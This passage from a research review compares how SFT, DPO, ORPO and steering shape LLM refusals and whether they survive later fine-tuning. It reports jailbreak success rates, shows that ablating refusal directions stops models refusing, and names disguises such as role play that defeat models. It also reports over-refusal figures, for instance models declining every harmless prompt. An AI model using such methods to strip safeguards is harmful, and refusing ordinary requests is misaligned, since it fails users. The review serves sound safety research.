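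This is strong evidence against treating such protection as permanent, but only indirect evidence about constraints on hidden states. Only one of the six methods, Vaccine, acts on activations, which it disturbs while the model learns to refuse. The six did not include circuit breakers or RefusalGuard. *TamperBench* (2026) is an open toolkit that applies protective methods and then tests the resulting models over many fine-tuning settings, which would make it easier to give these two methods the same test.

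*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared the effect of benign fine-tuning on DPO and on three methods that change hidden states while the model is running. The best of the three used flow-based steering, which learns how to move the hidden states. The table gives averages over three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

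| Measure | DPO before | DPO after | Steering before | Steering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, one kind of disguised prompt | 2.7% | 43.6% | 30.8% | 60.2% |
| ASR, another kind | 1.7% | 14.9% | 19.8% | 35.8% |
| Over-refusal | 27.7% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 30.8% |

DPO was still safer than steering on both kinds of prompt after fine-tuning, although it lost more of its protection on one of them. Steering is not a loss term, and the researchers did not recompute it for the fine-tuned models, which may have disadvantaged it. Even so, acting on hidden states was not enough to make refusals last.

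### How training can bend towards safety-critical weights

Some protective methods keep weight updates at right angles to the directions that matter most for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this protection fails as training proceeds. Its theory concerns directions in the space of a model's weights, not its hidden states, so it applies to circuit breakers and RefusalGuard only by analogy.

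The theory measures sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much small changes to the weights alter the model's output probabilities, here for outputs that matter for safety. Springer and colleagues find that a few directions account for most of this sensitivity. Moving the weights a distance *s* along a direction with curvature λ causes a safety loss of about ½λ*s*², measured as a KL divergence from the original model. Moving them along other directions causes almost no loss. If 100 of 8 billion directions were sensitive, only about one 80-millionth of a random update's squared length would lie along them, so fine-tuning on an unrelated task ought to be safe.

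But updates are not random, and the gradient changes direction as the weights change. Suppose a model has one weight *a* that matters for the new task and one weight *s* that matters for safety. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −*a* − *as*.

1. Gradient descent pushes *a* by 1 + *s* and *s* by *a*. At the start, these pushes are 1 and 0, so the update is at right angles to the safety direction.
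2. After a short time *t*, *a* has grown to about *t*.
3. The push on *s* is now about *t* as well, and *s* has reached about *t*²/2.
4. The safety loss is therefore about ½λ(*t*²/2)², or λ*t*⁴/8.

With λ = 100, the safety loss is about 0.001 at *t* = 0.1 and 0.02 at *t* = 0.2. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version, in which the loss early in training grows at least in proportion to λγ²*t*⁴. Here γ, which is 1 in the example, measures how strongly the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions. The law predicts no loss if γ is zero.

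The proof shows that starting at right angles to the sensitive directions is not enough, but it does not rule out that staying at right angles would work. In the example, a developer who removed the *s* part of every update would keep *s* at zero indefinitely. This constraint would fail only if the sensitive directions changed during training. Springer and colleagues argue that they do, and recommend tracking them, but their main theorem treats them as fixed.

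Their experiments do not test the fourth power. They measured how far the weight changes from fine-tuning overlapped with the sensitive directions in two models, of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. In full fine-tuning, the overlap distinguished most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. Fine-tuning did not always cause damage. After LoRA training on dialogue summaries or school mathematics, the Llama model's harmfulness score was 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before.

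The measurements in *RefusalGuard* don't show the pattern either. Without the penalty, Llama's ASR rose by 4 points in the first 100 steps and by 10 points in the first 200, which is 2.5 times as much, where the law predicts 16 times. These measurements don't refute the theorem, because ASR is a different quantity from the theorem's KL divergence and 100 steps may already be too late for the law to apply.

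*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that alignment made the safety-related Fisher information smaller and flatter, and that benign fine-tuning then sharpened it again in the last layers' MLPs. This weakens the premise that an aligned model starts in a region of sharp curvature. However, it supports the broader argument that sensitivity changes during training, which could make a fixed constraint out of date.

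### Drift and robustness in the R2D2 study

If lasting refusals depend on preserved geometry, one might expect to predict robustness from how far the refusal directions have moved. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* by training two copies of Mistral-7B, one with SFT on ordinary conversations and the other with R2D2, a form of adversarial training that keeps updating a pool of attacks and trains the model to refuse them. R2D2 has no term that fixes hidden states.

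After 500 steps, the main refusal-related directions had turned by up to 43 degrees from an early checkpoint in the R2D2 model and up to 53 degrees in the SFT model. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time against the R2D2 model and 57.8% against the SFT model. Lan and colleagues conclude that the amount of drift does not explain robustness. That is a reasonable caution against using the angle as a safety score, but two runs are too few to rule out that drift does harm, and the model that drifted more was the less robust one. The SFT data also contained ordinary conversations rather than refusals, so training on it was less likely to make the model robust.

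R2D2's robustness also came at a high price in over-refusal:

| Step | R2D2: ASR | R2D2: over-refusal | SFT: ASR | SFT: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

The R2D2 model never combined strong robustness with ordinary usefulness. At step 50, it gave no helpful answers to 60 ordinary requests. By step 500, it gave clearly helpful answers to 25% of them, but the attack success rate had risen to 61.3% for new attacks made against that version of the model.

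The measured direction also changed location. Lan and colleagues looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without disturbing the model's outputs on safe prompts. In the R2D2 model, it was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100 and in layer 0 from step 250. Removing a small group of such directions at step 500 raised over-refusal from 22.8% to 96.8%, whereas removing a refusal direction in most earlier experiments had made models refuse less. A constraint that preserves whatever direction separates harmful from harmless prompts could therefore preserve something that helps the model comply.

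Changing the geometry of a model's internal representations may not require a geometric term in the loss. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, training on refusals with varied openings changed the geometry under an ordinary loss.

### Replies open to defenders of constraints

The R2D2 study compares two models that differ in many ways. The RefusalGuard experiment varied only the strength of the penalty, and both drift and ASR fell with each increase. Defenders of this view can argue that the RefusalGuard experiment is better evidence of causation, and that the R2D2 result mainly shows that researchers need to choose directions by testing their effects.

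Supporters of this view can respond to the results on continued training by distinguishing people who want to keep refusals from people who want to remove them. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can keep the constraint in the loss throughout training. Anyone who downloads a model can train it without the constraint, so for open models the protection has to come from the released weights.

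*Gradient Immunity* (2026) offers some evidence that released weights can keep such protection during benign training. Its safeguard aims to stop harmful examples from influencing the weights. Further benign training shifted the hidden states, but harmful and safe examples remained clearly distinguishable. Under harmful training, the safeguard must keep blocking every harmful example, because any it misses can change the weights and undo the safeguard.

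Developers who control how a model runs can also use its hidden states to detect harm without constraining them. Guan and colleagues trained a classifier on hidden states to block harmful responses. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had gone through DPO and then benign fine-tuning, the classifier reduced the average ASR on disguised prompts from 50.0% to 4.2%, with a small increase in over-refusal.

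## Whether the objective changes what is refused and how refusal is computed

Several studies have compared copies of one model trained with different objectives. Most also changed something else, usually the data, so differences in refusal between the copies may not be due to the objective.

### DPO after SFT in Hausa

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language that the model writes badly. They machine-translated 10,000 preference examples from English, and people corrected 3,000 of them. They trained some versions of the model with only SFT on the safe responses, and others with SFT followed by DPO. A language model judged the responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

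After SFT on the 3,000 corrected examples, the model refused 40.5% of the harmless prompts. DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the judge still rated every response to a harmful prompt as safe. The other scores suggest a less favourable explanation than DPO making refusals far more selective. In the table, language quality is scored from 0 to 1 on responses to harmful prompts.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Language quality |
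|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.24 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 25.5% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.35 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.04 |

After DPO, the model scored almost exactly as it had before any Hausa training, so DPO seems to have undone SFT. The sample responses are consistent with this. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the SFT model advised against it in Hausa, while the untrained model and the DPO model wrote garbled text about the shop. The judge counted the garbled text as safe because it gave no harmful help. All five versions scored 100% on harmful prompts, so that score can't be used to tell whether a model refused or was unable to write Hausa.

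The false refusal rates are also hard to trust. By the paper's definitions, a model gets at least half a point for helpfulness on every harmless prompt it does not refuse. The DPO model's reported false refusal rate is 11.0%, so its helpfulness score should be at least 44.5%, but the reported score is 25.5%.

Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations lowered the SFT model's false refusals from 40.5% to 24.5% and improved its Hausa. It made no difference to false refusals after DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues say this is because both responses in the extra pairs were safe, so the model learned little from these pairs about when to refuse.

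### Opposite effects in Arabic

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) applied SFT and then DPO to five instruction-tuned models that can write Arabic. They tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts and used another model to count refusals. SFT on refusals alone made three of the models refuse at least 96% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, so the researchers mixed refusals with ordinary examples for the main runs. Refusals made up 5% of the mixture chosen for the four models in the table. The researchers estimated the effect of DPO on the fifth model instead of measuring it.

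Each pair of percentages gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful ones.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Implied distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% | 2.0 → 2.4 → 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% | 2.1 → 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% | 1.9 → 2.2 → 2.0 |
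| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% | 1.9 → 2.3 → 2.3 |

DPO made both Qwen models refuse fewer harmful and harmless prompts, and made Llama refuse more of both. When both refusal rates rise or fall together, the model may only have become more or less likely to refuse in general, without getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The last column separates the two, using a standard calculation from signal detection theory. The calculation assumes that the model gives each prompt a harmfulness score, that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of the same width, and that the model refuses every prompt scoring above some threshold. Under these assumptions, the two refusal rates determine the distance between the groups' average scores. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 18.6% of harmless prompts, so the threshold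 is 0.9 standard deviations above the harmless average. It refused 92.4% of harmful prompts, so the threshold is 1.4 standard deviations below the harmful average. The averages are therefore 2.3 standard deviations apart.

SFT increased this distance in all four models. DPO left it about the same in two and reduced it in the other two, so its main effect was to move the threshold. The calculation is rough, since real scores may not follow bell curves, and it concerns refusals rather than hidden states. Even so, it does not support the idea that DPO discriminates better than SFT.

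One version of the pairs for harmless requests ranked one helpful answer above another, and the second ranked an answer above a refusal. According to the theory by Haldar and colleagues, the second version should work better. In runs with the same file arrangement, it changed refusals of harmless requests by one point or less in three models and raised them by three points in Llama.

Zbib and colleagues also warn against relying on single runs. Two Llama runs with the first kind of pair differed only in the order of the data files, which the training software reshuffled by default, yet one model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the other 74.8%. Reducing the share of refusals in the SFT data from 30% to 5% cut the larger Qwen model's refusals of harmless prompts from 30.6% to 18.8%, a bigger change than DPO made.

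The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model likewise gained almost no safety from DPO after SFT, although each stage used different data.

### SFT, reasoning and ORPO on three base models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Plain SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Reasoning-based SFT added reasoning about whether the request was harmful to the training responses, before the answer or refusal. The third method, ORPO, used a weight of 0.1 on the preference term.

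They tested the models on 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, of which 60 were plain and the rest disguised in six ways. They measured over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | Reasoning-based SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, WildJailbreak | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| | ASR, StrongREJECT | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
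| | Over-refusal | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ASR, WildJailbreak | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| | ASR, StrongREJECT | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| | Over-refusal | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | ASR, WildJailbreak | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| | ASR, StrongREJECT | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| | Over-refusal | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest ASR in all six comparisons, although its lead over reasoning-based SFT on Qwen's StrongREJECT prompts is too small to mean much. A summary in the paper's appendix says reasoning-based SFT produced the largest reduction, but these figures contradict it. ORPO also refused fewer harmless prompts than plain SFT in every model. A lower threshold for refusing could not produce both improvements, so this is better evidence for preference optimisation than the Arabic results are.

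Reasoning helped a great deal on StrongREJECT and reduced over-refusal, almost to zero in Gemma. It helped much less on WildJailbreak. In one example, the Llama model reasoned that a request for coded posts spreading rumours about a public figure was creative writing and therefore safe, and then wrote the posts.

ORPO may have slightly reduced the models' general ability. On 200 exam questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama answered 35.5% correctly after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. With so few questions, a difference of this size could partly be chance.

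ORPO's training data differed from that of the other methods, although the paper describes the data as fixed. ORPO needs preference pairs, so the researchers matched the 4,000 safety prompts against the original BeaverTails collection and obtained a separate set of 11,179 pairs. This set seems to contain no general instructions. If so, over three passes the ORPO models saw about 33,500 safety examples and the SFT models saw 12,000. ORPO's advantage could come from the extra safety data, the different response texts or the preference term.

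ORPO's loss also contains the SFT loss, so the comparison tests adding a preference term to SFT rather than replacing SFT with preference optimisation. The researchers tested no on-policy method such as RLHF, because the data a model generates during training would differ between runs. The results therefore provide little evidence about preference optimisation in general.

### Comparing refusal directions

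Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction at every layer of each model. They then measured the cosine similarity between the directions of differently trained copies. These directions are comparable because the copies started from the same weights and so share roughly the same coordinates.

In all three models, each kind of training rotated the refusal direction away from the base model's. The directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning-based SFT. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers (angles of 37 and 44 degrees). Two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

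The researchers present this as an effect of the training objective, but plain and reasoning-based SFT use the same loss and differ in the texts the model learns to write. Adding reasoning to those texts changed the refusal direction more than adding a preference term did, even though ORPO's data also differed. This fits the view that refusal texts matter more than the objective, and fits less well with the view that preference optimisation creates a distinct kind of refusal. Some similarity between SFT and ORPO was likely anyway, because the SFT term dominates ORPO's early updates when the preference term has a weight of 0.1.

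The response format may explain part of the difference. After reasoning-based SFT, Gemma and Qwen began their responses to both harmful and harmless prompts with a marker that opens the reasoning. Refusal need not be determined before that marker, so a direction measured just before it could differ only because the decision comes later. However, Llama's direction also differed, even though Llama often refused plainly harmful requests without visible reasoning.

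The length of the direction, relative to the average hidden state, followed a similar pattern. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked in the middle-to-late layers after SFT and ORPO, then declined. After reasoning-based SFT, it rose gradually with no sharp peak. In Gemma, it kept growing into the late layers after ORPO. Resampling the prompts barely changed most directions, with similarities above 0.9, but similarities were only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models.

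### Locating the components that cause refusal

A refusal direction shows where harmful and harmless prompts differ, which need not be where the model decides to refuse. Activation patching tests for causes by copying part of one computation into another:

1. Run the model on a harmful prompt and record the gap between the logits of its likeliest refusal token and its likeliest compliance token. Say the gap is 4.
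2. Run it on a harmless prompt and save the activations. Here the gap is −2.
3. Run the harmful prompt again, but replace the output of one component with its saved output from the harmless run. Suppose the gap falls to 1.
4. Divide the change by the full difference between the two prompts. This gives (1 − 4)/(−2 − 4) = 0.5, so this component accounts for half of the difference.

An effect of 1 means that the replacement fully reproduced the harmless result, and 0 means that it left the gap unchanged. If the gap had risen to 6, the effect would be −0.33, meaning that the component had been suppressing refusal on the harmful prompt.

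The researchers first patched the hidden state after each layer and kept the five layers with the largest effects. To choose attention heads within those layers, they used attribution patching, a faster approximation. It estimates the effect of every component without a separate run for each, by multiplying the difference between the component's two activations by the gradient of the logit gap. The estimate can have the wrong sign, so they then used exact patching on the MLPs and the five highest-ranked heads.

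In Llama, the strongest component after plain SFT was an attention head in layer 30, with an effect of −0.33. The same head had an effect of −0.20 after reasoning-based SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. An MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect after reasoning-based SFT, at +0.90, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both gave fairly even effects across components, between +0.24 and +0.47, whereas reasoning-based SFT relied unevenly on two late MLPs, at −0.44 and +0.25. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods.

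The training method changed which components carried refusal, and the starting model mattered at least as much. SFT concentrated the effect in one head in Llama but spread it evenly in Gemma. In Gemma, reasoning-based SFT again differed from the other two methods.

These maps are incomplete because the search for individual components covered only the five highest-scoring layers, and scoring layers by patching them whole favours late ones. Replacing the whole hidden state after the last layer always produces the harmless prompt's output, however the model was trained. Refusal that looks evenly spread in the searched layers might therefore depend on a few components in earlier layers. In Gemma, the ranking of components was also unstable for SFT and ORPO. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, compared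 with 0.93 for reasoning-based SFT.

Nguyen and colleagues link these patterns to particular weaknesses. After SFT, Llama complied with 65% of harmful requests presented as role play. They attribute this to its reliance on attention heads. Qwen resisted role play better but was more vulnerable to requests with altered spelling, even after ORPO. The link is plausible, but the study used only 60 prompts for each type of disguise, and no experiment altered the components to test whether the weaknesses changed too.

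### Steering the trained models

The researchers steered Gemma and Qwen by adding α times the refusal direction at two sets of layers. "Recognition" layers were those where the direction was longest relative to the hidden states, and "execution" layers were those where patching had the largest effect. The table shows the effect of raising α from 0 to 20 on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and the MMLU questions.

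| Model | Layers | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | Recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| | Execution | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning-based SFT | Recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| | Execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | Recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| | Execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
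| | Execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Steering at the recognition layers usually reduced ASR more than steering at the execution layers, and the researchers conclude that it is consistently more effective. Qwen after ORPO was an exception at this strength, as steering at the execution layers lowered ASR slightly more and left MMLU intact. For Qwen after reasoning-based SFT, where the two sets of layers coincided, steering lowered ASR only from 32.4% to 30.8%.

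Small differences in the table mean little. Both rows for a model should start from the same score, because steering adds nothing when α = 0, yet the starting MMLU scores for Qwen after ORPO are 7.5 points apart. The researchers also did not report over-refusal when they steered towards refusal, and a model that refuses more requests of every kind would also have a lower ASR.

Llama was affected far more. At α = 10, its MMLU accuracy fell to zero after SFT and ORPO, and to 4% after reasoning-based SFT. Scores so far below chance suggest that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Nguyen and colleagues infer that Llama's representations of safety and general ability overlap. A simpler possibility is that Llama's hidden states are shorter. The researchers did not scale α to the length of the hidden states, so the same value disturbs a model more when its hidden states are short.

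Steering single attention heads did not help. In Gemma after SFT, it barely changed ASR, perhaps because other components compensated. In Llama, the software for this experiment disturbed the output even at α = 0, so that failure is weak evidence about the head itself.

### Testing the three-way trade-off

From these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose a "trilemma". Safe refusal, they argue, should satisfy three conditions, and none of their methods met all of them:

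- Refusal should not depend too heavily on a few components.
- Steering a model towards safety should preserve its general ability.
- Small, local edits should be able to correct the model's refusals.

The first and third conditions conflict almost by definition, because if many components contribute equally to refusal, changing one of them can't affect refusal much. This conflict would apply to any training method.

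The evidence on the second condition is weaker. Gemma kept its MMLU accuracy under steering after all three kinds of training, so whether accuracy holds up seems to depend more on the model than on the objective. The paper counts ORPO as failing this condition because ORPO training leads to over-refusal, but over-refusal is not the same as losing ability under steering.

Gemma after ORPO is nearly a counterexample. Refusal was spread across its late components. Steering whole layers away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the attack success rate rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% and general ability, measured by MMLU, stayed at about 45%. The model fails the third condition only if a correction has to target a single component.

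Reasoning-based SFT takes more compute per answer because the model writes out its reasoning, but this drawback isn't one of the trilemma's three conditions. The trilemma is best read as a description of nine trained models, not as a limit on every method.

### DPO moved hidden states less than SFT

ORPO looked safer than SFT in those models, but an earlier comparison found DPO less safe than SFT. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models on 4,000 disguised harmful requests with safe responses, adding harmful responses for DPO. They trained either all the weights or only a LoRA addition. These are the results without any general data. The conversation score is from MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10.

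| Model | Weights trained | ASR before | ASR, SFT | ASR, DPO | Conversation, SFT | Conversation, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 40.1% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 6.64 | 7.64 |
| | LoRA | 40.1% | 7.8% | 29.4% | 7.64 | 7.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 18.3% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 6.06 | 7.37 |
| | LoRA | 18.3% | 0.5% | 11.2% | 7.31 | 7.58 |
| Mistral-7B | All | 56.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.08 | 2.04 |
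| | LoRA | 56.7% | 7.2% | 40.0% | 6.20 | 6.53 |

SFT improved safety more than DPO in every case except when all of Mistral's weights were trained. In that case, both methods reduced the attack success rate to almost zero and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. DPO usually preserved this ability better than SFT.

Mou and colleagues ran 400 harmless and disguised harmful prompts through the models before and after training. At each layer, they measured how far training had moved the last token's hidden state. DPO moved it less than SFT did and changed the weights less. They attribute DPO's smaller gain in safety to these smaller changes.

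How far training moves a model depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on the loss, so DPO may simply have trained the Qwen and Llama models less. The Mistral result shows that DPO can change a model drastically under some conditions.

The distance that training moves hidden states also does not determine how far apart it leaves the harmful and harmless groups. The earlier averages, (5, 6) for harmful prompts and (2, 2) for harmless ones, are 5 apart. If training adds (10, 0) to every hidden state, each state moves by 10 and the averages stay 5 apart. If it adds (0.6, 0.8) to the harmful states and subtracts the same from the harmless ones, each state moves by only 1, but the averages end up 7 apart. The smaller shifts under DPO are therefore consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that DPO separated the groups more in small models.

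Several differences could explain the disagreement with the ORPO results. ORPO keeps a full SFT term, which DPO lacks. The ORPO study started from base models that hardly refused, whereas this study started from chat models with some safety training, and the preference data also differed. Together, the two studies make it hard to defend a general claim that preference optimisation is either safer or less safe than SFT.

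The choice of which weights to train also had a large effect. LoRA changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, yet with SFT it moved the hidden states of harmless prompts less and those of disguised harmful prompts more. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the input directions that each weight change responds to. For LoRA, these were nearly at right angles to the main input directions of the original weight matrix, with similarities typically below 0.1, while for full training the similarities were above 0.4. However, they compared only eight directions from each matrix, and the original matrix has thousands, so changes outside the main eight could still affect the model's abilities.

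### Small changes in hidden states

Chopra measured a cosine similarity of 0.980 at layer 22 after refusal SFT. For vectors of equal length, this corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.98), or 0.2 times their length. If most of each hidden state is common to all prompts, a shift of that size could be comparable to the difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt.

The similarity at layer 22 also changed little during training, falling from 0.984 at 400 training examples to 0.980 at 2,000. Over the same range, the similarity of the sparse-autoencoder descriptions fell from 0.762 to 0.707. Someone who tracked only the layer 22 similarity might conclude that training had nearly finished after 400 examples.

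Refusal training changed the hidden states less than fine-tuning on an ordinary task, logical inference, which ended with similarities of 0.960 for the states and 0.557 for the descriptions. Chopra did not train a DPO model, so the experiment can't show whether SFT's changes are unusually small or large for safety training.

### Why one direction is an incomplete measure

Most of these comparisons reduce refusal to one direction, but a difference in means always produces exactly one direction, however many features a model uses. Suppose harmless prompts have the hidden state (0, 0), plainly harmful prompts (4, 0) and harmful prompts written as stories (0, 4). With equal numbers of each harmful kind, the harmful average is (2, 2), so the refusal direction is (0.71, 0.71), which neither kind lies along. Removing this direction moves the two kinds to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so a model could still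 separate both from harmless prompts.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. For example, two models could use the same two features in different proportions, with differences in means of (2, 1) and (1, 2). The cosine similarity between these directions is 0.8, about the same as between SFT and ORPO in Gemma. It could also be 0.8 if the second model had replaced part of the first model's direction with a new feature.

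Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for several directions at once in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected hidden states before and after safety training and fitted the linear map, plus a constant shift, that best turned the first set into the second. They then split the map's changes into perpendicular directions, ordered by size.

The largest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, and removing it at layer 25 stopped the trained model from refusing. Several smaller directions responded to features of a request's wording, such as a hypothetical setting or a mention of role play. When Pan and colleagues removed one small direction at layer 14, the model stopped refusing one family of disguised requests but continued to refuse others. Other directions almost perpendicular to the usual refusal direction predicted refusals about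 as well, which suggests that the usual direction combines several features.

They also counted how many directions were needed to account for most of the change at each layer. After SFT, one direction was enough in the first ten layers, and the number peaked around layer 20 before returning to one at the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising to the last layer. This looks like a clear difference between the objectives, and they suggest that DPO's paired data led to more varied outputs.

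However, according to the paper's appendix, their SFT model learnt to label each prompt as safe or unsafe rather than to write refusals, while the DPO model learnt to prefer full refusals with explanations. A model that only has to choose between two labels needs little more than one direction at its last layer, so the contrast may come entirely from the training texts rather than the objectives. A fair test would train both models on the same refusals and measure several directions in each, including their effects on different kinds of harmful request.

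## Whether refusals survive later fine-tuning

The objective used to teach refusals and the objective used in later fine-tuning both affect how long refusals last. A claim such as "DPO is more durable than SFT" could be about either. A developer might teach refusals with SFT and then run DPO on general preferences, or teach them with DPO and then fine-tune the model on a customer's documents with SFT. Most experiments vary only one of the two objectives.

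### Refusals taught with SFT and with DPO

Guo, Chen and colleagues, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further refusal training in three ways: SFT on 256 safety examples, SFT on about 10,000, and DPO on safety preference pairs. They then fine-tuned each version with ordinary SFT on harmless examples from Alpaca. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI.

| Extra refusal training | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
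|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Neither objective protected the refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the DPO model scored between the two SFT models, which differed by 26 points. The amount of safety data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the objective. The paper does not give the number of DPO pairs, so it is unclear which SFT model is the fairer comparison. The 7-point gap between DPO and the larger SFT run is also small, since a repeat of the SFT measurements elsewhere in the study gave 83.0% and 63.4%, a difference of 19.6 points instead of 26.

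Guo and colleagues conclude that the fragility does not depend on the alignment algorithm. Their evidence for DPO comes from one set-up on one model, but in the NEST experiments a Mistral model also lost most of its DPO-trained safety during later SFT.

Whether the later training used LoRA or updated all the weights made a larger difference. With LoRA, 100 examples raised the ASR of the two SFT models to only 24.5% and 11.0%, and 5,000 examples raised it to 58.8% and 31.2%. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also cut the same models' MMLU scores by 14 to 16 points, so it affected much more than refusals. The researchers did not repeat the LoRA test on the DPO model.

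Reinforcement learning can also teach refusals, and *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison of GRPO with a modified objective that favours models whose reward stays high when later training changes them. Both methods started from the same models, used the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and did equally well on safety at first. During later fine-tuning on Alpaca, the modified objective preserved more of the safety reward in both a Mistral and a Qwen model. The objective used to teach refusals can therefore affect retention even when it makes no visible difference beforehand. The comparison does not show how SFT or DPO would have done on the same prompts.

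### The output-routing account

Guo and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but disrupts what they call output routing, the late computation that turns recognition into refusal. They studied this in the SFT model trained with 10,000 safety examples, so it is an open question whether refusals taught with DPO fail in the same way.

Their main measurement is Fisher sharpness, which estimates how strongly a small change to a block of weights can affect refusals. It takes three steps:

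1. For each harmful prompt, compute the gradient of a refusal's log-probability with respect to the weights in the block.
2. Turn each gradient into a matrix by multiplying every pair of its entries, and average these matrices over the prompts.
3. Take the largest eigenvalue of the average. This is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction.

Suppose a block has two weights, and two prompts give the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average matrix has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sharpness is 9. If the refusals are typical of what the model writes, changing the first weight by 0.1 causes a KL divergence of about ½ × 9 × 0.1², or 0.045. The same change to the second weight causes a divergence of about 0.005.

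Safety training lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP. As a control, Guo and colleagues trained a model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and gave it the same fine-tuning. Its sharpness on science answers rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer's MLP. They interpret this difference as a sign that fine-tuning damages the route to refusal in particular.

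The rise in sharpness could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. The researchers used fixed refusals as targets, so if the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the size of the SFT gradient on its logit grows from 0.01 to 0.1 and the square of that gradient grows a hundredfold. A model would therefore look flatter when newly trained and sharper once it refuses less. The science model lost less of its skill, with accuracy falling from 90.9% to 77.4%, so its sharpness should rise less. But the location of the change is more informative than its size, because a poorer fit does not by itself explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers and rose in the last.

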